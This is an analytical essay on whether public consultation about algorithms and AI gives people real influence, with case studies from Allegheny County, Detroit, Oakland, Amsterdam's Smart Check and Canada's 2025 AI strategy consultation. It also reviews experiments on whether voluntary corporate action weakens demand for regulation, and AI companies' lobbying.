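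Ovadya and colleagues offer a more ambitious defence. They call government action crucial but insufficient, because companies know more about their systems and can act faster, AI crosses borders, and some governments are undemocratic. They suggest that companies could develop democratic methods first and governments could adopt them once they work. They also make a commercial argument to companies, that sharing some decisions costs much less than belated compliance with regulation or a forced break-up under antitrust law. An executive could easily take that as a reason to hold a forum in the hope of avoiding a law, though Ovadya and colleagues want both.

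## What happens when public agencies consult people about algorithms?

Public agencies answer to elected governments, and courts can overturn their decisions. People whom an agency consults about an algorithm could therefore shape a decision with legal force, which a company's panel cannot offer them, but often their advice changes little. Gordon (2026), who has spent nearly two decades designing ways to bring residents to public meetings, writes in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* that local governments reliably ask for people's views but are not inclined to act on them. Gordon sees "political power in holding a meeting" but very little in analysing what people said there.

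In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) blame the way agencies keep records. They studied 22 documents about three American cases: a risk score for child-welfare reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania; police facial recognition in Detroit; and a surveillance law in Oakland, California.

### How an objection drops out of the record

Pandey and Saxena call their explanation the "legibility trap", after the political scientist James Scott's idea that states simplify the world in order to administer it. An agency falls into the trap when three conditions hold together:

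1. It can account only for the consultation it has documented.
2. It settles how to document people's input before it consults anyone, through contract terms, ethics-review templates and report formats.
3. The objections that would constrain it most do not fit those formats.

A request for better data security fits the format of a consultation workshop, because officials can log it and show what they did about it. But a parent who says that the county should not score families at all is not suggesting a change to the design, so the official writing up the meeting has nowhere to record the objection. The agency can then truthfully say that it consulted the community and deploy the system largely unchanged. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and more sincere facilitators would not prevent it, because the agency chose the format before the workshop began.

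### Allegheny County's family score

Allegheny County has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, the tool scores the family's risk, and staff consider the score when deciding how to respond. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes years of preparation that included community engagement, an ethical review and independent evaluation. The county has since helped other places that were considering similar tools.

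In its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services called community engagement a priority and counted six meetings about the project. Pandey and Saxena compared this with the county's process evaluation, which lists agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as the people consulted. None of the documents names as a participant any family whose records feed the tool.

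The evaluation reports that people at community meetings asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters replied that it used only data the county already owned. The evaluation doesn't mention any discussion of whether poverty should count as a sign of risk to a child, and the ethical review didn't raise the question either. The review said it was hard to imagine an ethical case against using the most accurate instrument available, which assumes that the county should be scoring families.

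The county probably consulted more widely than this account suggests. A public records request on MuckRock, a site that helps people obtain government documents, mentions three open community meetings involving more than 30 stakeholder groups, as well as the early sessions for selected stakeholders and funders. Affected parents might have attended the open meetings, but if the county wanted their views, it could have recruited them directly.

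Researchers consulted affected families in a 2019 study that Pandey and Saxena cite, and the families objected to treating poverty as a fault. Rhema Vaithianathan, who co-wrote the study, belonged to the team that built the county's tool. At least one of the tool's makers had therefore heard the objection three years after the tool went into use, but Pandey and Saxena found no trace of it in the county's documents. The county's 2024 evaluation measured accuracy and racial disparities, which are important to check. An independent study had found that the score alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between Black and white children in the reports selected for investigation, which staff reduced to 9 per cent through their own judgment. But no result on accuracy or disparity could address an objection to scoring families at all.

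### Detroit's contract renewal

In Detroit, the demand not to deploy facial recognition did reach the people with the power to decide. The police had acquired the software under a 2017 contract and used it with Project Green Light, a programme in which businesses stream camera footage to the police. By 2020, a coalition of civil rights groups had opposed the software at several City Council hearings.

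On 29 September 2020 the council voted to extend the contract. Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the councillors that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate, explaining his vote, said that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that this turned a charge of racial injustice into a preference about policing, which the council could outweigh with a competing one.

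Their evidence for this is thin. They took the exchange from a report by WDET, a local radio station, whose journalist chose which remarks to quote, yet they treat it as part of the official record. Tate or a colleague may have answered Petty at more length. The opponents also lost a vote in an elected council, rather than having their demand filed and ignored. Residents could see who had voted for the contract and try to remove them. Residents could also fairly complain if nobody had answered the point about race.

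Pandey and Saxena describe a further harm, the exhaustion of people who testify repeatedly without getting a substantive response. Petty said she was "beyond exhausted" after years of organising. One person's remark can't show how common this is, though Arnstein described the same weariness among Model Cities residents in the 1960s.

The campaign did win a change in the law. In 2021 Detroit passed an ordinance that requires public review and a council vote before police or other agencies acquire surveillance technology. But the ordinance has an exception for "exigent circumstances", or emergencies, which lets the police continue or expand surveillance without the normal approval. According to Pandey and Saxena, the police define what counts as exigent, and the approval process moves to a closed session. Petty predicted that repeated extensions would let the police get round the law.

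### Oakland's commission

Oakland has the strongest participation law of the three places. It set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, after residents campaigned against a surveillance hub at the city's port. A later ordinance requires the commission to review any surveillance technology before the city acquires it. The City Council may approve the purchase only after considering the commission's advice and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties will be protected. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed a similar law.

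Pandey and Saxena contrast the wording of this ordinance with Allegheny's list of questions and answers. Allegheny County reports that it has engaged the community, while Oakland's council needs community engagement before it can act. Pandey and Saxena call the result a "binding no", which is slightly misleading, since the commission only advises and the elected council decides. The commission would rank no higher on Arnstein's ladder than many advisory committees, but it has more influence than they do because the law doesn't let the council skip its review.

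The police can still obstruct the review. In 2021 Secure Justice, a campaign group, sued, alleging that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff to pursue missing documents. Pandey and Saxena see this as another instance of the same trap. Oakland could no longer ignore the commission, so the dispute shifted to whether officials would obey the law.

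They draw a general lesson for people who want the law to give participation "teeth": a duty to consult would favour whatever input is easiest to document, because officials would have to prove that they had complied. That could well happen, but neither the emergency exception nor the missing documents is an example. Detroit's exception limits a demand that the council had plainly heard, and Oakland's police allegedly withheld records that the law obliged them to share. Both are ordinary failures of drafting and enforcement, like those that weakened the FTC's order against Facebook. Lawmakers can narrow an exception or pay for staff. Oakland's ordinance also created a legal duty that critics could sue over, which families in Allegheny lacked.

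### How much can 22 documents show?

Pandey and Saxena read each document for five features, such as whom it quotes, how it describes people's input and what it leaves out. One of them did the main coding, and the other coded all 22 documents independently. They settled disagreements by discussion and published no reliability statistic, so readers can't tell how often they agreed beforehand. They defend this as normal in interpretive research, but recommend reporting such statistics in future. The missing statistic matters most for judgments about what a document leaves out, and many of their disagreements concerned that category.

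They identified omissions by comparing official documents with what communities had said elsewhere. They planned to include one document by a community group for each case, but their list has none for Allegheny. The objection about poverty comes from the 2019 study, which is not among the 22 documents.

Three cases, chosen because they differ, can illustrate a mechanism but can't show how often it operates. The theory is hard to refute, because Detroit's renewal counts as the trap and Oakland's partial success as the trap moving elsewhere. Pandey and Saxena do say they would be wrong if a co-design process made a public AI system genuinely accountable with no outside legal authority behind it. They found no such case in the research they reviewed.

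A simpler explanation for much of what they describe is that officials may refuse to drop a system because they want it, however well they have recorded the objections. Gordon's account of local government also suggests this, since it concerns what officials have reason to do with people's input. If this is right, better records will make little difference unless somebody can also make officials act on them.

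### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam helps test the two explanations because opponents there put their demand to stop in writing. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model to select which welfare applications an investigator should examine. Dutch officials had reason to be careful. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud in a scandal involving an algorithm, and it resigned in 2021. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city wanted a fair model that would also keep people out of debt, since applicants who receive too much money have to pay back the excess.

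Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw jointly investigated the project, and their findings appear in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and scored each welfare application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. A high score could lead to an investigation, in which officials may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of the city's investigations of applications had found nothing wrong.

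In autumn 2021 the developers presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council told the city to stop. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was disproportionate and affected citizens' fundamental rights. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform for the city, the members also objected to treating age as a sign of fraud and to using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

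The developers removed age and some other variables, following the advice about how to build the model but rejecting the advice not to build it, as the legibility trap predicts. But the city had the refusal in a letter, so a gap in the records can't explain the decision to continue. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, told the reporters that the whole council was never going to support the idea and that there was "too much emotion" in the group.

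The developers also tested the model for bias, and the results kept changing. The table shows which groups each method was more likely to flag wrongly. It is based on the joint investigation and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Method | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch applicants | Women |
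| First version of the model | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30%; those with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Western ones | Men, by 14% |
| After the city reweighted the training data | Almost no difference between Western and non-Western applicants | Men, as before |
| Live pilot, 2023 | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

These comparisons depend on the measure the city chose, which was the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones. The city could instead have measured the share of flags that were mistaken. On that measure, the same model was worse for Dutch applicants, at 39.6 per cent against 33.3 per cent for non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that narrowing the gap on one measure had widened it on the other.

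Choosing between these measures means deciding who should bear the consequences of mistakes, and voters elect councillors to make that kind of choice. Amsterdam's city councillors first heard about Smart Check in March 2023, when the city had worked on it for years and was about to launch the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. Officials had consulted the Participation Council more than a year before they told the city council. No one has shown that consulting benefit recipients caused the delay, but the city could describe its consultation on Smart Check as thorough while its councillors knew nothing about the project.

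The pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the joint investigation, the model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed a closer look. Openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable, reporting better performance, fewer false positives and an inconclusive bias test. The journalists' account is easier to check because Lighthouse Reports published the figures for each group. But the city calculated those figures itself, since privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, and it couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

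In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The council endorsed his decision in April 2024. The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

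Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a crucial role in the project. The Participation Council got some variables removed, and its warning about discrimination proved sound. Yet the city disregarded the council's main recommendation for 20 months, and ended the project only after the pilot produced results that an alderman did not want to defend before elected politicians. The council's letter may have made the project harder to defend, but the reason the alderman gave for ending it was the bias in the pilot. Caseworkers, whom the city had also found to be biased, then went back to screening applicants.

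The Participation Council lasted only two more months. In January 2024 the city council repealed the ordinance that governed it because an evaluation had found that the participation system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Nothing in the decision connects the repeal to Smart Check. The city planned a new participation system, and in the meantime officials would consult organisations representing benefit recipients.

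One official record does fit Pandey and Saxena's theory. The Dutch government keeps a public register of algorithms, and its entry on Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness*, still lists the benefits the city expected, including more equal treatment and fewer unnecessary investigations. The entry names the impact assessments and marks the model as out of use. Although it was edited in September 2025, it mentions neither the Participation Council's objection nor the pilot's results.

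### Canada's thirty-day consultation

The Canadian government consulted the public about AI policy as a whole in a "national sprint" from 1 to 31 October 2025, to inform a new national strategy. More than 11,300 people and organisations answered the online survey, and a task force appointed by Evan Solomon, the AI minister, wrote 32 reports. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) calls the sprint the largest public consultation in the ministry's history.

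Most of the survey's 26 questions asked how to develop or spread AI. Seven were about selling AI and growing Canadian companies, including what would help "our champions own the podium". Three were about safe systems and public trust, and none asked whether some uses of AI should be off limits. But respondents could write what they liked, and many raised objections anyway. The ministry's summary reports strong scepticism about generative AI and calls for strict regulation, independent audits and penalties.

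According to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, the summary of the consultation attributes views to "respondents" without making clear who held them or how many did. A government that reads such a summary can choose the findings that suit it. Even exact counts would describe only the people who chose to answer, and of the 1,860 respondents who named their sector, 35 per cent worked in technology.

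The ministry used language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort about 64,600 answers into themes. Human reviewers checked the work at several stages to ensure that the system categorised at least 90 per cent of responses correctly. At that minimum, more than 6,000 answers would be in the wrong category, and unusual objections could be among the easiest to misfile. The ministry also took parts of the summary directly from the models' output. All four suppliers had a commercial interest in the strategy, and Cohere's chief AI officer sat on the task force. Using their models was a poor choice for an exercise meant to build trust, although none of this proves that the models' output was biased towards industry.

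Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, credited the ministry with being open about its use of AI. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* argued that scientific reviewers would have severely criticised the method. The ministry released the responses as public data, which let outsiders test its summary. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* counted keywords about growth, productivity and harms in the answers and found a divided public. Keyword counts are crude because someone who writes "privacy" may be worried about it or praising existing protections.

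Some critics refused to take part. More than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy* (2025), accusing the government of seeking legitimacy for a decision it had already made. They wanted a fairer survey, a task force with more human rights expertise, and a deadline extended to 2 February 2026. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the government kept to its timetable and published its summary on 2 February, the date the critics had proposed as the new deadline.

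The critics then set up their own People's Consultation on AI. It asked whether Canada should adopt AI as well as how, according to *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI*, a statement from the civil liberties coalition ICLMG. People could send a short comment, write a more expert submission or hold a small local gathering, and the organisers planned to publish all the comments online in March 2026, as Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada's 30-day rapid sprint* reported.

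The boycott denied the government some of the legitimacy it wanted, but it also meant the official dataset included fewer of the people most likely to press for regulation. Other non-government organisations did submit policy papers, many of which called for regulation. The organisers of the People's Consultation could ask broader questions than the ministry had, but they could not make the government respond.

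Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. It aims to add nearly C$200 billion to the economy, create 250,000 AI-related jobs in five years, and raise AI adoption from just over 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034, according to Xinhua's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026). The plan also includes AI training for all Canadians and a public supercomputer, which match consultation requests for AI literacy and Canadian-controlled computing.

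The government was much less specific about protection. Baxter (2026) noted in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* that the strategy promises to shield workers and children from harm but gives few timelines or details. Ha (2026) made the same criticism in the headline *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*. Conservative politicians and independent experts also called the 50-page document "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026).

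This outcome is consistent with the critics' charge that the government had decided beforehand, but doesn't prove it. Respondents had asked for investment as well as regulation, and a government elected to raise growth might have written a similar strategy without consulting anyone. The sprint also didn't replace Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, because the bill containing it had already expired in Parliament.

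## Does offering participation weaken the demand for regulation?

Canada's consultation came too late to kill a bill, but other cases are harder to judge, because participation could make a law less likely in several ways:

- Voters hear that a company is consulting the public, conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem, and stop asking for a law.
- Officials see less need to act.
- Campaigners spend their time inside the company's process instead of working on a bill.
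- Companies cite the process when they lobby against a rule.

The best evidence concerns voters, but it comes from research on a slightly different question: whether voluntary action by firms reduces support for binding regulation, an effect called "crowding out". Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled the idea as a game between a company, activists and a regulator. When a regulator is present, the company restrains itself to avoid a public rule, and the activists boycott it to make a rule more likely. It takes experiments to find out whether real people respond to a company's restraint by wanting fewer rules.

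### Pledges about plastic and pesticides

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) found the largest effects, in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*. They asked American voters, environmental activists and government officials whether they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described a voluntary industry programme and asked again. The programme was either demanding (plastic containers with 70 per cent recycled content) or modest (30 per cent), and either all companies or only half took part (Malhotra, 2019).

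The activists included 2,374 supporters of Audubon, a bird conservation society, and 1,722 people who had signed a petition on climate change. The table shows how much their support for regulation changed on a 100-point scale. Each person answered questions on three issues, so some figures are ranges.

| Voluntary programme | Audubon supporters | Petition signatories |
|---|---|---|
| All companies, demanding | Down 20 to 21 | Down 17 to 19 |
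| All companies, modest | Down 13 to 16 | Down 10 to 13 |
| Half the companies, demanding | Down 2 to 3 | Down 1 |
| Half the companies, modest | Down 1 to 3 | Between no change and up 1 |

The number of companies that joined mattered much more than what they promised. Voters and officials also became less keen on strict rules, again mostly when the whole industry joined. When Malhotra and colleagues simulated the politics, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 per cent of cases if companies did nothing, but in only 16 per cent if every company made a modest promise and 4 per cent if every company made a demanding one.

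Some of that drop is reasonable, because a ban has less left to achieve if every company really does clean up its packaging. The modest programmes are more worrying, because a small improvement caused most of the drop that a large one did.

In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill doubted that companies' real voluntary pledges on environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals reduce support for government regulation. They ran two experiments using material from actual corporate campaigns, with over 2,800 participants recruited to resemble the US population.

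In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's promises on plastic waste. Some also learned that the company supported, or opposed, a bill requiring deposits on bottles. The promises had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They made Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible, but they didn't make it better at persuading people to support or oppose the bill.

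In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to move as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views about them and Malhotra and colleagues had found the most crowding out on that issue. Participants read about Walmart's efforts and an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Their support for regulation rose by about 3 points in 100 compared with people who hadn't read about Walmart, and by about 5 points compared with their own earlier support.

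Their explanation is that two reactions nearly cancelled out. Participants who read about Walmart thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support for regulation. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a new rule, which was associated with more support.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Coca-Cola and Walmart are single companies, and Malhotra and colleagues also found little effect when half of an industry stayed out. But Kim and colleagues repeated the industry-wide version and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, which was only marginally significant. That drop is much smaller than the drops among activists in the table, although activists may react differently from the general public.

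In two other experiments, reported in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) found that when companies announce a new practice, such as selling only cage-free eggs, support for a law requiring it can rise, though the effect differed with people's politics. Perhaps conservatives who distrust regulators are reassured when a business accepts the standard first.

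Exposing a hollow AI panel may not make the public demand a law, judging by an experiment on a similar question. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava (2022) studied 2,112 Swiss adults. Some read about voluntary green measures by supermarkets or car importers. Others read the same text followed by a magazine-style article accusing the firms of greenwashing (exaggerating how green they are). A comparison group read about parliamentary procedure. The accusation lowered belief that the voluntary measures worked by 0.68 points on a 7-point scale. It had no significant effect on support for either of two proposed laws, compared with the group that read about procedure.

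The effects varied with people's political and environmental views. People on the left, and those most concerned about the environment, became less supportive of regulation after reading about the voluntary measures. The accusation reversed part of this drop but did not raise their support above the comparison group's. People on the right became more supportive of regulation after reading the accusation. Kolcava did not randomly assign people's views, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result. If they hold up, voluntary measures reduce support for regulation most among the people most inclined to demand it.

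In earlier work with Lukas Rudolph and Thomas Bernauer, Kolcava had found some crowding out. Their 2021 article, "Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad", is listed on the *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives* page of the Swiss research programme NRP 73. Voters may be easier to reassure about factories abroad than about packaging in their own supermarket.

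### From pledges to participation

These experiments all tested voluntary action by firms rather than participation. No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people about an AI company's public-input programme changes their support for an AI law.

The closest test on AI is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), in which a representative sample of 2,142 Americans saw messages about AI's environmental effects. Positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. Good news about AI can therefore lower the demand for rules, but these messages were about the technology's benefits, not how companies make decisions, so news that a company has consulted 1,000 people may not have the same effect.

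Even the direction of the effect is hard to guess. An invitation from one company looks more like Walmart's pledge than like an industry-wide programme, and most people will never hear about it, which suggests a small effect. But the effect could be larger because a panel lets a company claim that the public has already spoken, which using recycled plastic does not. It could also go the other way, since people who take part may come away wanting more regulation.

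Participation might weaken the demand for regulation by making people trust AI companies more. The evidence on whether trust lowers that demand is mixed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people with more trust in AI were less supportive of government intervention, while people with more trust in government were more supportive. A larger survey in seven countries found no significant link between support for regulating AI and trust in either technology firms or government. Both findings are correlational, so neither shows what would happen if a company earned more trust.

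### What did the public want in 2026?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, carried out that seven-country survey in December 2025, with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents in every country strongly supported regulating AI. They then chose between pairs of made-up proposals, which varied at random in whether the aim was innovation or safety, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

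People preferred government authority to self-regulation by firms, but only slightly. The gap was roughly a quarter of the 12-percentage-point gap between safety and innovation, or about 3 points. Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government, Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Overall, respondents wanted governments in charge of AI in policing and war, but had no clear preference about who should be in charge of AI in the workplace.

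American polls in June 2026 found much larger majorities for public control. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of 1,007 likely voters wanted government review of the most capable models to be required, while 22 per cent wanted it to be voluntary. Voters aged 18 to 34 were less supportive, with 50 per cent wanting required review. Voters overall preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 per cent, and only 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI. The report's publisher, the AI Policy Institute, is an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

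A week later the polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults with different questions and got similar results. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a risky one. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49 per cent would give government the final say and 16 per cent the company, while 35 per cent weren't sure. Forty-three per cent thought AI companies had designed the rules they propose for themselves mainly for their own benefit, while only 9 per cent thought the rules were mainly meant to protect the public.

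These polls and the seven-country experiment got different results partly because they used different methods. A poll that asks only whether review should be voluntary or required focuses respondents on that choice. In the experiment, people weighed that choice alongside two others, and they cared more about safety than about who would provide it. A company panel that convinced people it was making AI safe might therefore satisfy some who tell pollsters they prefer a public regulator.

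These figures are some evidence against crowding out among voters. After three years of public-input programmes, large majorities of Americans still want binding rules, and few trust the industry to write its own. But we can't tell from the polls how much support there would have been without the programmes, and if most voters have never heard of them, we can't infer much about their effect from high support for regulation. The safest conclusion is that any crowding out so far has been too small to end majority support for regulation.

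### Officials and campaigners

Regulation also depends on officials' willingness to write laws, which opinion polls don't measure. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues are the only ones here that included officials, 923 in one round and 608 in another. More than three-quarters of them worked in local government, and fewer than one in ten of those invited completed the survey. The finding that officials reacted to voluntary programmes in the same way as voters is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how a member of Congress or a European commissioner would respond to a chatbot company's citizen forum, especially if the company were also lobbying them.

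Campaigners matter because somebody has to turn vague majority support into pressure for a particular bill. The activists in the same experiments were more willing than one might expect to drop a demand once a whole industry had promised to improve. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show little about whether voluntary efforts lead activists to shift their campaigns from legislation to companies.

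Dana and Nadler describe how activists have turned to companies in recent years, putting substantial resources into persuading and pressuring firms such as McDonald's and Walmart. One reason commonly given in the United States is that federal legislation is slow or impossible to get. If that is why, Congress was already blocked when activists began working with companies, and a company's invitation may have given them something to do rather than taken them away from a bill that could pass.

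Experienced groups also know the risk, as the Canadian boycott of the "national sprint" showed. Smaller groups may find it harder to refuse, since an invitation from a large company can bring money, contacts and publicity. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours campaigners have spent on AI companies' panels, or what they would have done instead.

### How do AI companies influence the law?

Companies don't need to change public opinion if they can influence lawmakers directly. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules or the regulator to serve its own interests. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research and 9 the management of information. A public-input programme could serve several of these purposes, because it generates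 research and can direct attention to how a chatbot behaves rather than to whether the company should release the model.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, political donations and the hiring of former officials. They found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles. Companies disregarding existing laws, or interpreting them in self-serving ways, featured prominently. The most common justification for capture was the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

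The 27 mechanisms include ethics-washing but not public participation. The omission is interesting because Abeba Birhane also led the 2022 paper that warned against letting participation replace democratic politics. Participation may be missing because companies rarely use it this way, or because journalists rarely report it when they do.

The counts are a poor guide to how often capture happens, and the paper doesn't present them as one. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Two people read each article, and before discussing their disagreements they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35.

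*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of the ethical language in OpenAI's public statements, found significant ethics-washing. It concluded that outsiders must impose accountability on AI companies because occasional events and partnerships are not enough. But a company's public statements can't show what it asked lawmakers for in private.

### OpenAI and Meta in Brussels and Washington

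In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper on the draft AI Act, arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. TIME obtained the paper through freedom-of-information requests and published it in June 2023. The text that the European Parliament approved that month did not automatically class such systems as high-risk. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

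OpenAI wrote that paper eight months before it announced its first grants for democratic input, so it wasn't using the grants as cover at the time. The timing in May 2023 looks more suspicious. On 24 May, Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. OpenAI announced the grants on 25 May, and on 26 May Altman said the company had no plans to leave. But earlier that month he had asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful AI models, which suggests OpenAI wasn't trying to replace regulation with a panel.

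Meta was more openly critical of the AI Act. In June 2023 its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, signed an open letter in which more than 150 business figures warned that the Parliament's draft would harm European competitiveness. Meta held its first Community Forum on chatbots that October. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

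In the United States, the main fight has been over preemption, where federal law or policy blocks states from regulating AI. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that companies should get relief from the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. It argued that differing state rules would slow American companies competing with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises companies' "pleas for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation" because they tie domestic law to competition with China. According to the Financial Times, lobbyists for Meta and other large technology companies supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

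OpenAI's offer is the clearest example of a company proposing something voluntary in place of binding rules. But OpenAI offered cooperation with the government and access to the company's knowledge, not public participation. If public-input programmes were an important lobbying tool, this offer would have been an obvious place to use them.

Election spending came next. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Brockman was acting personally, not for OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg's company, Meta, set up its own committees to support state candidates friendly to AI, and the New York Times reported in February 2026 that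 it planned to spend $65 million that year. Meta said that inconsistent state laws threatened American innovation. Birhane and colleagues describe these separate efforts as a single new super PAC formed by Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and Zuckerberg.

OpenAI published its collective alignment study in the same month that Leading the Future started. Such coincidences are bound to occur when large companies continuously consult the public and try to influence legislation. Evidence of intent could be an internal memo proposing a forum to stop a bill, or a lobbyist telling legislators that a bill was unnecessary because users had been consulted. No such evidence about these programmes appears to be public.

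Anthropic's record also makes a simple link between consulting the public and opposing regulation unlikely. It ran a public-input programme in 2023, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Companies that consult the public are on both sides of the fight over regulation. Their lobbying money threatens a strong law much more directly than their panels do.

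### OpenAI's nonprofit commission

The closest case to participation aimed at a regulator began in April 2025, when OpenAI set up a commission to advise its nonprofit parent. The company had proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, were reviewing the plan because they oversee charitable assets. Dozens of California charities and community groups had asked the state's attorney general to step in.

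The commission's convener, Daniel Zingale, had worked for three California governors. Its four advisers included Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the union that became the United Farm Workers. The commission held listening sessions with community organisations and, by OpenAI's count, heard from more than 500 nonprofit and community leaders. OpenAI had asked it how the nonprofit's philanthropy could do the most good, especially in California, not whether the nonprofit should control the company.

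In early May, OpenAI reversed its position on control and said the nonprofit would stay in charge. It credited discussions with civic leaders and with the two attorneys general. The announcement came three weeks after OpenAI named the advisers and more than two months before they reported. The commission's report, in July, urged OpenAI to fund the nonprofit generously, and OpenAI promptly announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups.

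A sceptic would say that OpenAI was courting organisations that might otherwise press the attorney general to block its plans. The choice of members and the focus on California fit that reading, but they also fit OpenAI's own account that it wanted local advice before giving away a great deal of money. OpenAI was less friendly to critics it had not invited. While defending it against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, its lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed the restructuring. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing them, and some of the recipients called the subpoenas intimidation.

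If the commission was meant to soften the review, it had limited success. In October 2025 the attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead on conditions that OpenAI accepted in writing. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. The foundation also received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. Critics had wanted a nonprofit board independent of the business, but nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed.

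## Is participation the better option where governments fail to regulate?

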